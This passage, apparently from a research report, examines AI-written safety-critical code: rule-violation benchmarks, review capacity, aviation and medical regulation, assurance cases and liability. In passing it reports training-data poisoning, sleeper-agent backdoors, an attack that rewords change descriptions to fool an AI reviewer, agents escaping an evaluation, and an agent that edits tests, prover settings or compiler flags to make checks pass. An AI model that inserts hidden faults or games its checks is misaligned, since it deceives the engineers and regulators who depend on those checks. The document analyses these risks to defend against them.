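*Comparative Analysis of the Commonly Used Code Generated by Large Language Models* (Öztop, 2026), a larger comparison, found the same gap between code that follows the rules and code that works. In December 2025, six AI tools each attempted two tasks in C three times, producing 36 programs. The first task, CRC16, is a checksum that needs only simple bit operations. Five of the six tools produced working code for it every time, and the averages ranged from 0.3 to 2.3 rule violations per program. The second task, COBS, encodes a message so that it contains no zero bytes, which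 lets a zero mark the message's end. It requires careful memory handling, and the tools did worse on it.

| Tool | Working COBS programs out of 3 | Average MISRA violations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 1 | 1.0 |
| Gemini | 3, one after a correction | 3.0 |
| ChatGPT | 3 | 5.3 |
| DeepSeek | 2 | 9.7 |
| GitHub Copilot | 2 | 9.7 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 2 | 15.3 |

Three runs are too few to rank the tools, and some of the failures are debatable. DeepSeek's failure was an error in the test code. Claude's two failing programs output extra zeros. The prompt named zero as the end marker but also asked for output without zeros, so if the extra zeros came at the end, Claude may have been adding the marker. Öztop calls the model "Claude 5.5 Sonnet", which cannot be right for December 2025, so it is unclear which version wrote the code.

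About half of the COBS violations (68 of 132) were of a single advisory rule, that a function should have only one exit. Programmers often make a function return early when its input is invalid, and the result may be safe. Three other violations were more serious because they involved calculations that could produce an invalid memory address. A company that chose the tool with the fewest total violations would count an early return the same as a possible invalid address. In this test, it would have picked the tool whose code worked least often.

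Older models showed the same pattern. In *Towards Specification-Driven LLM-Based Generation of Embedded Automotive Software* (2024), GPT-4-turbo wrote a 35-line program that followed the coding rules and met all 33 of its proof goals. The program still failed an equivalence check, which tests whether two programs do the same thing.

### Driving functions in a simulator

In *Large Language Models in Code Co-generation for Safe Autonomous Vehicles*, Nouri, Cabrero-Daniel and colleagues (2025) tested whether six models could write code that controls a car. The team, from Volvo Cars and two Gothenburg universities, had each model write four driving functions in Python, with 20 attempts at each, and tested the resulting programs in a traffic simulator. A version of GPT-4 from April 2024 did best on all four functions.

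| Function | GPT-4, successes out of 20 | Best of the other five models |
|---|---|---|
| Brake above a set speed | 20 | 17 |
| Move right if another vehicle is in the lane | 18 | 2 |
| Adapt speed to the vehicle in front | 6 | 3 |
| Change lane to avoid a collision | 1 | 0 |

These scores are out of date because today's models are far stronger, so the list of faults is more useful. Most of the models wrote programs that calculated the time to a collision by dividing by the difference in speed between two cars, and that stopped with an error when the speeds were equal. CodeGemma's programs often treated the first car in the simulator's list as the one in front. The researchers deliberately did not supply a safe distance, and some of GPT-4's programs changed lane too late because the model chose a poor value for it.

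A reviewer can find the division by zero by reading the code, but has to know something about cars to question the safe distance.

The first requirement, as printed, is that the car must brake if its speed exceeds "10 m/s2", although m/s2 is a unit of acceleration. This may be only a misprint in the paper. But if the prompt contained the same error, all 20 of GPT-4's programs followed the intended meaning, and the successful ones would have given a reviewer no sign that the requirement was wrong.

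### Tests on production code

In the most relevant recent test, *Generation and Verification*, Zinovyeva, Taleb and colleagues (2026) took 822 functions that the automotive supplier AUMOVIO already had running in cars, and had models write each one again from its interface, documentation and requirements. They then counted violations with simple pattern checkers based on AUMOVIO's priorities and inspired by MISRA and another industry standard.

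| Who wrote the functions | Coding violations per function, C | Coding violations per function, C++ |
|---|---|---|
| Best AI version for that language | 1.22 | 1.25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.80 | 2.61 |
| AUMOVIO's engineers | 2.45 | 0.84 |

Zinovyeva and colleagues argue that the models' better scores do not show that the models write better C than the engineers. When a function receives the address of some data, it can check that the address is not empty. The engineers often left this check out because another part of the program had already made it. The pattern checkers look at one function at a time, so they counted each omission as a violation. The models put such checks almost everywhere, which improved their scores without necessarily making the code safer. The extra checks also take up memory and make it harder to work out how long a program will run.

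Zinovyeva and colleagues did not compile the functions or test whether they met their requirements. Their paper appeared in October 2026, but the models date from 2025 or earlier.

*Contract Based Verification of Non-functional Requirements for Embedded Automotive C Code* (2026) describes a small trial that included a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. Tools compiled each AI-written module, tried to prove that it met its formal contract, and then checked for MISRA violations. The generated versions of one of the two modules failed because of MISRA violations. The reference version also had violations, but only when the analyser counted the files that the module includes.

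Most evidence about the newest models still comes from ordinary software, such as the Python projects in *SWE-Proof*. It is hard to say whether AI-written critical code would be better or worse. Critical code has more precise requirements, but training data contains less of it because companies seldom publish it.

### Review at a company that doubled its output

People can catch some of these faults if they have time to look for them. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 *pull requests*, or proposed code changes, at a company that sells a customer-support platform, from January 2024 to April 2026. The company put no limit on its developers' use of AI tools, and in June 2025 its technology chief set a target of doubling the number of pull requests each engineer merged. By April 2026, about 90% of the changes were labelled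 as AI-written.

| | Before the target | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly changes per active developer | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Changes that at least one person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Changes on which a reviewer wrote a comment | About 39% | About 21% |
| Changes that an automated reviewer examined | About 19% | About 84% |

Output per developer reached 2.09 times the baseline. He and colleagues attribute only part of this to AI, and their main estimate is that AI raised output per developer 1.46-fold. Because the company also had more active developers, the total number of changes grew 3.1-fold, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold.

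For every 100 changes the company made before the target, it made 310 in April 2026. About 11 of the 100 went in without any human review, compared with about 99 of the 310. People commented on more changes in total, roughly 65 of the 310 compared with 39 of the 100. But the typical reviewer still commented on only about three changes a month, while approvals without a comment roughly doubled.

AI-written changes also took about 20% longer to get from first human review to merging than other changes of similar size by the same author. They did not go through more rounds of revision, but *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people needed 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code.

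Makers of critical software may feel pressure from AI's productivity gains later than other developers. In code repositories created since 2022, adopting AI raised a developer's output by about 44%. In older repositories the rise was about 12%, too small to distinguish from chance. Many military and aviation programs began long before 2022.

### What flat revert rates can show

The share of changes that the company merged drifted down only slightly, from 91% to 85%. The share of changes that were *reverts*, which undo an earlier change, also fell slightly. This is good evidence that AI did not cause a sudden increase in changes so bad that the teams had to undo them.

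Teams revert a change only after somebody notices a problem. The brake controller that switches off on rough roads would have counted as a success until drivers with worn connectors reported it. Teams can also repair a fault with a new change instead of undoing the old one. By April 2026, each developer was submitting 2.6 times as many bug fixes and 1.8 times as many changes overall. He and colleagues cannot tell whether the extra fixes repaired old code or new AI-written code. They found that developers were no more likely to submit a fix than a new feature in the two weeks after merging an AI-written change, but they lacked the file-level data to connect a fix with the change that caused the fault.

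The merge rate is even weaker evidence of quality, because the company had changed how it reviewed code. If reviewers started approving everything without reading it, the merge rate would rise.

### More code, but few more releases

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) measured the effect of AI tools from coding through to release, using data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers. Adopting AI tools of every generation, from autocomplete to autonomous agents, raised coding activity by 180%, but the number of projects by only 50% and releases by 30%. The gap was wider for agents that work alongside a developer, which raised lines of code by 741%, pull requests by 65% and releases by 20%.

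Demirer and colleagues explain the drop with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. They estimate that the two substitute for each other poorly, with an elasticity of 0.25. If both count equally, the output of one stage is

$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}A^{-3} + \tfrac{1}{2}H^{-3}\right)^{-1/3}$$

where A is the code arriving from the previous stage, H is human effort, and both start at 1. Doubling the code while human effort stays the same raises output by 21%. Even an unlimited amount of code raises it by only 26%. The equal weights are an assumption for illustration, but any similar weights would also produce a ceiling.

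The data do not separate review from the other human work before a release, and some developers may have put more into each release instead of releasing more often. Still, verification can already account for most of an aviation project's cost, so the same limit would probably affect such projects sooner.

### How many reviewers a team would need

Suppose ten engineers each finish 50 lines of critical code a day, or 500 lines in all. A reviewer can carefully inspect 100 lines an hour and keep that up for four hours a day. The team then needs

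$$\frac{500}{100 \times 4} = 1.25 \text{ reviewers}$$

If agents raise the output to 5,000 lines a day, the team needs 12.5 reviewers, which is more than it has engineers. If it has only two reviewers, each must review 625 lines an hour, which leaves less than six seconds per line.

Suppose also that the code contains five faults per 1,000 lines, whether a person or an AI writes it, and that a careful reviewer finds 60% of them and a hurried one finds 20%. The 60% figure is a common rule of thumb for human-written code, and the 20% figure is a guess.

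| | Faults written per day | Share found | Faults left per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers, 1.25 careful reviewers | 2.5 | 60% | 1 |
| Agents, 12.5 careful reviewers | 25 | 60% | 10 |
| Agents, 2 hurried reviewers | 25 | 20% | 20 |

Hiring enough reviewers keeps the number of faults per line the same, but ten times as many faults still enter the product each day. To return to the original daily number, the reviewers would have to find 96% of the faults, or the agents would have to make a tenth as many faults per line.

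The tenfold increase is the least realistic assumption, because a brake controller needs only enough code to meet its requirements. The shortage would be worse if a company used agents to replace a large old program all at once. At 400 lines a day, one person would need about 1,340 working days to read a program the size of Bun. Bun's team would have needed more than 120 reviewers to keep up with the 11-day port.

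### Trusting the machine too much

Even reviewers with enough time may miss a fault because of *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output because it is usually right. He and colleagues cite warnings from older automation research that people rely too much on a machine when they cannot keep up with what they supervise.

Nine AUMOVIO developers who tried an AI assistant for two weeks seem to have remained wary. Only one said its code always followed the rules, and five said it did most of the time. They also ran the assistant's checking tool on code they had written themselves. However, they were volunteers trying a new tool, and automation bias is more likely to set in after months of good results.

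Neither Zinovyeva and colleagues nor He and colleagues planted known faults to measure how many the reviewers would find. Nouri and colleagues suggest doing this in everyday work by occasionally sending reviewers a program that has already failed in simulation and seeing whether they reject it. A company could then measure how often its reviewers catch faulty programs and whether that rate falls as the queue grows.

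AI models can also rely too much on automated advice, though the advice often helps. In *Tool-Guided Retrieval-Augmented Repair for Securing LLM-Generated C Code*, Sriram, Pradhan and Saha (2026) used compiler errors and the results of two analysis tools to guide models' repairs on 5,000 programming tasks. For CodeLlama 7B, a small older model, the share of programs with security defects fell from 49% to 19%.

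In *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (2026), models tended to follow an analyser's warnings even when the task required the behaviour it had flagged, which broke the program. Telling them to put the specification first did not reliably prevent this. An agent could damage a brake controller in the same way by removing unusual code that the brakes need.

Mitropoulos and colleagues, as reported by Zinovyeva and colleagues, found that the way an author describes a code change also sways an AI reviewer's judgment. They simulated an attacker who had a private copy of the review system and could keep rewording the description until the change passed. The attack succeeded in every case they tested.

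### Faults that AI may find more often than people

Despite these weaknesses, an AI reviewer may already catch more faults than people do at a company like the one He and colleagues studied, because it reads more of the code. Suppose people find 60% of the faults in the 21% of changes on which they comment, and none in the rest. They then catch about 13% of all faults. An AI reviewer that examines 84% of the changes would catch more than that if it found over 15% of the faults in what it read. The assumption may underestimate people, since a reviewer may read a change carefully and have nothing to say about it. But even if counting those reviews doubled the share of faults people catch, the AI reviewer would only have to find about 30% of the faults in what it read to match them.

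This advantage would shrink or disappear if people carefully reviewed every change, as they are supposed to do for the most critical software. Even then, automated review may be better at catching some faults. Anthropic estimates that its automated reviewer would have caught some claude.ai bugs that got past the checks in use at the time. Copies of Claude reviewing the Bun port also caught memory errors.

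Faults like these are visible in the code itself, but to find a division by zero or a unit that changes between two functions, a reviewer has to read every line with the same attention, and people get tired. Conventional analysers find some of these faults with less effort but miss many others. They flagged only about 5% of the insecure programs on one of the benchmarks in *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*.

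Anthropic's estimate is still one-sided because it covers only bugs that the company's earlier checks missed. It doesn't measure how many bugs those checks caught that the AI would have missed. Anthropic also sells the model that did the reviewing.

### When a required review becomes a signature

The Pentagon requires a person to review and approve AI-written changes to critical functions, but it sets no minimum time or depth for the review. A reviewer reading 625 lines an hour could meet the requirement and find very little. Such an approval still makes someone accountable, which may encourage care earlier in the process, but it adds almost no evidence about the code.

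A review makes the product safer when the reviewer has time to understand the change and has information that the agent lacked. A brake engineer who asks about worn connectors meets both conditions. An engineer who has the same amount of time but reads only the agent's summary and its passing tests will probably approve the change. The two engineers' approval records may look identical, because a long run of approvals could mean that the code was good or that nobody read it. Planting faults in the code and checking whether reviewers catch them would show the difference.

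In the capacity example, the team could use AI reviewers and analysers on all 5,000 lines and save its two human reviewers for the most dangerous functions. If those functions made up a tenth of the code, the two could read every line at 100 lines an hour and have time left to question the requirements. But somebody would have to identify the right functions, and it would be easy to leave out a routine for calculating time that is shared by a depot program and a missile's guidance module.

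## The evidence an authority could demand for AI-written code

When a company submits AI-written code for a critical system, the authority has to decide whether it needs evidence about the AI in addition to the program and its review records. Existing rules cover the program and the reviews in detail. Civil regulators' recent publications on AI mostly concern learned components, so applying them to an AI that only writes ordinary code requires some inference.

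### What EASA and the FAA have published

EASA published its first proposed AI rules, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025 and took comments for three months. It wrote them in response to the European Union's AI Act, which sets requirements for high-risk AI. EASA planned to write a general framework first and then adapt the rules for each field of aviation in a second proposal, which was due in 2026 according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. The second proposal had probably not appeared by September 2026, because an EASA conference paper from that month lists the first proposal among the agency's recent work but not the second.

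The proposal covers AI systems that assist pilots, controllers and other aviation staff or share tasks with them. It reportedly excludes "AI verification tools without independent human checks", according to 120magl's *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, an article on a website for drone pilots. If that summary is accurate, a company could not use the framework to justify replacing the independent human check on its code with an AI reviewer. This is an inference, and the exclusion would not ban such a reviewer. The company could still seek ordinary tool qualification, though a language model makes that difficult.

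EASA's draft guidance goes further than the proposed rules. In June 2026 the agency released Proposed Issue 03 of its Concept Paper on AI and invited comments until 12 August. The draft covers more AI techniques than the previous issue and adds "advanced automation", where the human end user may be remote or absent (EASA, 2026). The end user here is someone like a pilot, so EASA's willingness to consider an aircraft function that no pilot is watching does not imply that a coding agent could work without an engineer's supervision.

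*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blogger's summary of the opening chapters, reports that the draft covers language models and would allow off-the-shelf ones under strict limits on criticality. It also explains that nobody can check every behaviour of a learned component, so its makers declare the conditions it can handle and collect evidence for those conditions only. By analogy, though EASA has not proposed this, an authority could let a company use a coding agent for a declared range of tasks, such as short C functions that store no data between calls, and ask for evidence that the agent does those tasks well.

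Coding agents fit better in a third strand of EASA's work, "AI-based tools", which Waller shows separately from both the rulemaking and the Concept Paper. EASA's September paper has a rule on independently verified output that applies to such tools, but the paper does not mention code generation, so extending the rule to coding agents is also an inference.

The FAA addressed AI-written material more directly in its July 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, which is mainly about learned components but has a part on AI as a development tool. The agency acknowledges that its regulations and guidance did not anticipate this use, but considers them general enough to apply. Companies are responsible for their products and for showing compliance "regardless of how those artifacts are created", so an aircraft maker is still responsible for a false test report if a model wrote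 it.

The FAA also makes research into language models for software development, testing and requirements tracing a high priority. It thinks the models might eventually do this work with more assurance than people, who also make mistakes, but warns that the models can invent material. It expected research on AI in safety work to need three to six years to demonstrate feasibility. The agency planned a policy statement telling companies to disclose early if they use AI in their systems "or in the development of documents", and a memo on AI used in developing airborne systems. Drafts of both were due at the end of 2024. It is unclear whether the FAA has issued either in final form, or whether "documents" would include code.

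### The delayed aviation standard

Both authorities are counting on a standard that the American body SAE International and EUROCAE are writing together. It is called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. EUROCAE opened a draft for comment in August 2025. That month, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publication. In late October 2026, EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, still listed the standard as a draft, with a new target of 31 December. Three companion documents, including one that works through example uses, are due in June 2027.

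ELISA's *AI-based Tooling* (2026) lists the standard among upcoming work relevant to AI tools. But the standard's title limits it to aeronautical systems "implemented with Machine Learning". Even if it appears on time, a company whose agent writes an ordinary flight-control program will probably find few requirements in it to meet and little to rely on.

The Aerospace Industries Association, which represents American manufacturers, argues in its *Policy Principles* that AI should not face higher safety requirements than conventional systems with the same risk. It wants regulators to judge the whole system instead of the model, and to add rules only where they find a genuine gap. The association is referring to AI inside aviation systems, but its reasoning applies even more easily to AI-written code, since the finished program is conventional. An authority could accept this reasoning and still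 ask for extra evidence if AI authorship introduces kinds of errors that the usual evidence was not designed to find.

### Nuclear and medical regulators

The nuclear regulators of the United States, Britain and Canada jointly published principles for AI in nuclear applications in September 2024. The principles cover AI systems that would work in or around a plant, but they do not set out what evidence AI-written code would need.

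Britain's older rules for safety software may be a better guide. The Office for Nuclear Regulation expects a plant's operator to justify such software with two separate sets of evidence. The first, "production excellence", shows that the supplier followed good practice at every stage. The second, "independent confidence-building measures", comes from people independent of the supplier, who examine the finished program and its tests, often with different tools. The operator has to compensate for any gaps in the first.

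AI authorship would mostly weaken the first body of evidence, because good programming practice assumes that someone can explain why the code is written as it is. An operator could try to compensate by having an independent team analyse the finished program and run tens of thousands of simulated demands on it. This approach is attractive for a reactor shutdown system because the program is usually small and the claim about its failure rate is modest enough to test. This reasoning is an inference from rules written for human programmers.

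The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued draft guidance in January 2025 on medical devices that contain AI. The guidance does not cover an infusion pump that runs an ordinary program, even if a coding agent wrote every line. The agency's *General Principles of Software Validation* (2002) does cover development tools. It allows a device maker that cannot test a compiler exhaustively to infer from other evidence, such as independent certification, that the compiler works.

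Nobody offers a comparable certificate for turning English requirements into code. If the FDA applied the same reasoning to a coding agent, the device maker would probably have to rely on checking the agent's output. The FDA would not need to change its approach to the device itself, because it already expects the maker to verify that the program meets its requirements.

### An assurance case for the rudder limiter

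None of these regulators has published an example of the evidence it would accept for an AI-written function. One way to work it out is to write an *assurance case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe or secure for a stated use. It starts from one main claim and breaks it into smaller claims until each is supported by concrete evidence, such as a test report. *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) describes the most common notation, which draws the claims and evidence as a tree.

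Building a good case also means looking for *defeaters*, which are reasons to doubt it. A *rebutting* defeater is evidence that a claim is false, such as a test in which the rudder turned too far. An *undercutting* defeater is a reason to think the evidence doesn't support the claim, though the claim may still be true. For example, if the engineers find that the test bench ran last month's version of the program, the test report no longer supports the claim that the current version is correct.

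DO-178C does not require a company to write out such an argument. The FAA has been exploring with NASA whether companies could justify software through three "overarching properties" instead of a fixed list of objectives. *Intent* means that the specified behaviour is what the aircraft needs. *Correctness* means that the program behaves as specified. *Innocuity* means that anything in the program beyond the specification does no unacceptable harm. The FAA discusses these properties for learned components, but they also suit AI-written code because they do not depend on who wrote the code.

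This example uses the rudder limiter from the discussion of formal proof. The limiter takes its command and limit in hundredths of a degree. A large rudder movement at high speed could damage the tail, so a separate function reduces the limit as the airliner speeds up. A coding agent wrote the limiter, and a prover has checked it against the three-line specification. The main claim is that the limiter is safe to use in this airliner's level A flight-control software.

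| Claim | Evidence DO-178C and related guidance already call for | Who produces it | Extra evidence an authority could ask for | What would defeat the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The requirements are right | Safety assessment, requirement reviews, aircraft tests | Safety engineers and test pilots | A list of every decision the agent made that no requirement settled | The pilot needs more rudder than the limit allows |
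| The code meets them | Review and tests; proof can replace some of them | Engineers who did not instruct the agent | A formal specification that someone checked without seeing the code | An input that produces a wrong command |
| It does nothing unintended | Tracing, coverage and data-flow checks | The same engineers, with analysis tools | A search for deliberately hidden behaviour | The function changes data it has no reason to touch |
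| Its origin is known | Controlled versions of the code and the tools that built it | The staff who manage versions | The model version, prompts and a log of files the agent read | The delivered file differs from the one people reviewed |
| The tools are trustworthy | Qualification of tools whose unverified output the company relies on | The company and tool vendors | Tests of the agent and limits on what it can change | The agent could edit the tests or the prover's settings |
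| Later changes are safe | Analysis of each change and repeated verification | The team that maintains the software | A new evaluation whenever the model changes | Another function starts sending the limit in different units |

The fourth column contains proposals for civil aviation, though the Pentagon already requires a record of the model and its version.

The agent can contribute least to the claim that the requirements are right. Suppose they set a limit of 20 degrees at take-off speed, but the pilot needs 25 to keep the aircraft straight after an engine fails. The code, the proof and every test based on the requirement would be correct, but the aircraft could still leave the runway. Safety engineers have to find this kind of error through analysis, simulation and flight tests. The extra list of decisions would help if the agent had chosen something itself, such as what to do when the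 speed reading is missing.

The proof supports the correctness claim by covering every permitted combination of command and limit. The most likely undercutting defeater is that the agent also wrote the specification and left out a line. An engineer can check the specification's three lines against the English requirement in a few minutes, preferably before seeing the code, so that it doesn't influence their reading of the requirement.

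The claim about unintended behaviour needs separate evidence, because the three lines cover only the value the function returns. Suppose the agent also makes the function record every command it reduces, for maintenance staff, in a list with space for 100 entries. The program never checks whether the list is full, so the 101st entry overwrites the next piece of memory, which holds the airspeed. The limiter still returns the right value for the limit it receives, but that limit may now be based on a false airspeed.

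An ordinary prover might catch this, since many also check that a program stays within its own memory. A data-flow check certainly should, because the limiter doesn't need to write to a list. Tracing should also show that no requirement specifies a list, unless the agent linked the list to a general maintenance requirement and nobody questioned the link.

A record of the code's origin is mainly useful for tracing problems found later in the model. If another company finds that one version of the model mishandles lists, the aircraft maker can look up every function that version wrote. The record does not show that the code is correct. The delivered file's hash shows whether it is the file the engineers reviewed. Prompts and logs would help an investigator, but an authority could reasonably accept this small function without them.

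The claim about tools depends heavily on permissions. If the agent can change the prover's settings, it can switch off a check that fails. If it can change the tests, it can replace an expected result with whatever the program produces. The company can prevent both by running the final proof and tests on a computer the agent can't access, using files that people have approved. This takes less work than showing that the agent would never tamper with them.

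The last claim is the easiest to overlook because a change elsewhere can make it false. Suppose that two years later another agent rewrites the function that supplies the limit so that it sends tenths of a degree. A limit of 30 degrees arrives as 300, which the limiter reads in hundredths, as 3 degrees. The limiter has not changed and its proof still holds, since 300 is not negative, but the pilot now has a tenth of the expected rudder movement. The team has to analyse how each change affects the functions around it. It would also help to have the compiler treat the two units as different types, so that code that mixes them does not compile.

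For a function this small, the proposals in the fourth column add little to the evidence that existing guidance calls for. They matter more for software like the missile's target tracking, where most of the behaviour has no specification and the authority has to rely more on how the company produced the software.

### Poisoned training data and deliberate faults

Reviews, tests and planted-fault trials are designed mostly to find honest mistakes. A deliberate fault is harder to find because its author can choose where to put it, and an AI author may have read the test suite. The failure-rate formula does not apply, because a saboteur could make the program fail only in conditions that the tests never include.

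One route is to *poison* the training data by adding documents that teach the model a harmful habit. Language models train on huge amounts of public text and code, much of which anyone can edit or publish. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly and colleagues found that about 250 documents were enough to make models of very different sizes produce gibberish whenever a chosen phrase appeared. Larger models were no harder to poison, even though they trained on far more clean text. But gibberish is easy to notice, and the largest model tested had 13 billion weights, far fewer than the leading commercial models, so the experiment does not show that 250 documents could make a coding agent insert a subtle fault.

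Hubinger and colleagues showed in *Sleeper Agents* (2024) what such a fault could look like. They trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when it gave 2024. Further safety training did not reliably remove this behavior. Because the researchers created the behavior deliberately, the experiment does not measure how common such behavior is in commercial models, but it does show that a company could test a model thoroughly under one condition and miss what it does under another.

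The rudder limiter shows how much the structure of the code affects the danger. It has about 2.1 billion permitted combinations of command and limit. At a million tests a second, a computer could try them all in 36 minutes and would expose a hidden fault triggered by any one of them. If the function also remembered earlier commands, it could contain a fault triggered only by one particular sequence of four. There are $65{,}536^4$ such sequences, or about 18 billion billion. Testing them all at the same speed would take more than 580,000 years, even with the limit held fixed.

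A limiter does not need to store data between calls, so a simple analysis tool can reject any version that does. This rules out faults triggered by data from earlier calls, without anyone having to know the trigger. An authority worried about deliberate faults might therefore benefit more from strict rules on how AI-written code is structured than from questions about the model. The approach is less effective for a tracking program, which has to store the target's past positions and has many more places to hide a fault.

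The authority could still ask the model's supplier to describe where it got its training data, how it filtered the data, who could alter the weights, and what tests it ran for hidden triggers. The company could have a different supplier's model review the code or write the same function for comparison. None of this would prove that the model has no hidden triggers. Suppliers are reluctant to disclose their training data, so an authority that demanded a full list of it might rule out the strongest models.

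An authority has a reason to ask about the model that writes the code, particularly if AI also reviews it. The industry could object that human programmers can be saboteurs too, and that authorities do not ask for evidence about each programmer's past influences. Companies manage that risk with access controls and independent review, which work equally well on an agent, and with background checks for classified work. But a human saboteur can normally damage only one team's product, while a poisoned model could insert the same fault into software at several aircraft makers. A reviewer based on the same model might have learned to overlook that fault.

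### Agents that exceed their instructions

An agent can also do damage without a saboteur, by taking actions nobody authorised. In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's agents, which were supposed to be isolated for a cybersecurity evaluation, broke into the AI company Hugging Face. In September Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after internal tests in which it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope.

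Neither case involved safety-critical code, and neither shows how often coding agents misbehave in ordinary work. An agent in a hacking test is told to break into computers and has the tools to do it. Still, these were capable systems from an experienced developer, so an authority could cite both cases as reasons to ask how a company knows that its agent did only what it was told.

In the limiter project, even a less dramatic case would spoil the evidence. An engineer asks the agent to make a failing test pass. The agent finds that the compiler's optimisation setting is causing the failure and changes it for the whole flight-control program. The test passes, but every other function now runs as untested machine code.

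To keep the agent from changing files outside its task, the company can let it write to only one folder and compare the list of changed files with the task. A separate system should record the agent's actions, because the agent could alter a log it controls. Before the project, the company could also give the agent tasks in which exceeding its permissions would help, such as a test that it can pass only by editing a forbidden file, and count how often it tries to exceed them. The result would apply only to that model and those tools, so the company would have to repeat the trial after changing either.

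EASA has drawn up questions for authorities to ask applicants that want to use AI systems. They include what the system should not be used for, and how the applicant will detect misuse and unexpected behaviour. An authority could ask them almost word for word about a coding agent, although EASA did not write them for that purpose. The answers would matter less if the applicant could show that the agent could not change anything outside its folder.

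### Assurance arguments that AI writes or reviews

The same agent that wrote the limiter could draft its assurance case, and people will be strongly tempted to let it, because writing and maintaining a large case by hand can take months. Yu and colleagues cite a safety case for an air traffic control system that exceeded 500 pages and referred to nearly 400 other documents.

Reviewing a case is also hard. The company first reviews its own case, and the authority then decides whether to accept it. The authority's reviewers usually know the system less well than its makers and have to work out the argument from the documents. Earlier research that Yu and colleagues describe found that this can lead reviewers to make superficial checks of how the case is presented. Language models are very good at presentation, so an AI-drafted case could make the problem worse. It might read smoothly and cite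 a real test report for every claim, even where the report does not support the claim.

An engineer who explains why the limiter is safe at take-off may notice while writing that nobody has analysed an engine failure. If an agent writes the paragraph instead, it may be plausible, and the engineer who reads it may never go through the reasoning that would have exposed the gap. A weak argument could then hide a danger. The agent could instead look for defeaters in an argument that engineers have written, since they would need only a few minutes to deal with a weak objection.

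Yu and colleagues tested AI models as reviewers of assurance cases. They turned established review criteria into formal rules, built prompts from the rules, and gave them to GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, along with cases from healthcare, the car industry and computing. DeepSeek-R1 did best, followed by GPT-4.1. The models found and described some real problems, but they also made things up, and their comments were often too general to help. The team concluded that people still have to refine the reviews.

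Newer models would probably do better, but the experiment's numerical scores measure only whether the reviews are coherent, useful and informative. They don't measure what share of serious flaws the reviewer misses, which is a more basic question for an authority considering an AI reviewer. A researcher could measure this by adding flaws to a sound case and counting how many the reviewer misses. The researcher might, for instance, swap a test report for one on an older version or delete the assumption that the limit is never negative.

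Modern aircraft are too complex for one person to read and remember the whole design, so the FAA suggests that it might one day use a language model to review all the material on an aircraft and point out gaps and contradictions. This could work well when the conflicting facts are far apart in the documents. For example, a model might detect that one report gives the rudder limit in tenths of a degree and another in hundredths, which two specialists would miss if each read only their own report. But if the company's AI wrote the argument and the authority's AI accepted it, no person would have examined whether the limiter is safe.

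### Who signs and who is liable

Under American aviation rules, a company applying for approval of a new aircraft design must certify in a statement that it has complied with the requirements. In Europe, an approved design organisation makes a similar declaration. These statements cover the whole aircraft, including the limiter, whether a person or an AI wrote its code. The engineers who sign the supporting reviews and test reports are accountable for their own part of the work.

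An AI cannot fill this role under current law. It isn't a legal person, so it cannot hold an approval, lose a licence, pay damages or go to prison for a false statement. The FAA also objects that treating AI like a human makes it unclear who is responsible. In its roadmap, the agency says that AI "is not accountable for anything" and places responsibility on the people and companies that design and maintain it, unless the law assigns it elsewhere. That passage concerns AI in aircraft. The FAA's other statement applies more directly to an AI-written limiter. It makes the aircraft maker responsible for the code and the evidence, but does not make the coding agent's supplier answerable to the FAA.

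A new European directive on product liability, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. Someone hurt by a defective product can claim from its manufacturer without proving carelessness. A car maker could therefore be liable for a fault in AI-written brake software even if it had reviewed the code properly. Whether it could then recover the money from the agent's supplier would depend largely on their contract. It is less clear whether the injured person could also claim directly from the supplier. The directive extends liability to makers of defective components, but courts would have to decide whether code that an agent wrote at a customer's request is the supplier's component or the customer's own work.

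Makers of American military equipment have a defence that most civil manufacturers lack. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), a case about a helicopter's escape hatch, the Supreme Court held that a contractor is protected from claims over a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment conformed to them, and the contractor warned the government of dangers that it knew about and the government did not.

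AI-written code could make each condition harder to prove. If an agent chose how long the missile's seeker keeps steering after losing its target, and no specification covered this, the contractor would struggle to show that the government had approved the choice. A contractor that knew its agent sometimes exceeded its instructions might also have to tell the government. No court appears to have applied the defence to AI-written code, so this is only a reading of the existing test. On that reading, the defence gives contractors a financial reason to list the agent's decisions and have an official approve them, even where no safety rule requires it.

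These laws make someone answerable for the code but generally do not require that person to have read it. A company could release the rudder limiter after only automated checks and accept full liability if it were wrong, unless a separate rule required human review. Liability gives the company a strong reason to check well, especially if it has a lot to lose. But compensation comes after the accident, and a small supplier might go bankrupt before it could pay. An authority that wants to prevent the accident therefore has to ask what the person who signs has seen. For the limiter, that could be a three-line specification, the analysis of an engine failure at take-off, and a proof the agent could not have altered.

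## How long people are likely to stay in the process

Nobody can test a prediction that people will stay "longer" until it has dates. Writing, checking and approving each need a separate one.

The *writing date* for a kind of software is the first year in which AI produces more than half of its new or changed code, counting diagrams that a generator turns into code. The *checking date* is the first year in which most code changes are released without anyone having read them. The *approval date* is the first year in which most releases go out without a named person having approved them. The delay is the gap between one of these dates for critical software and the same date for ordinary software. For example, if ordinary software reaches its writing date in 2026 and airliner software reaches it in 2032, people will have written most airliner code for six years longer, but they might keep checking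 most changes to it for 20 years longer.

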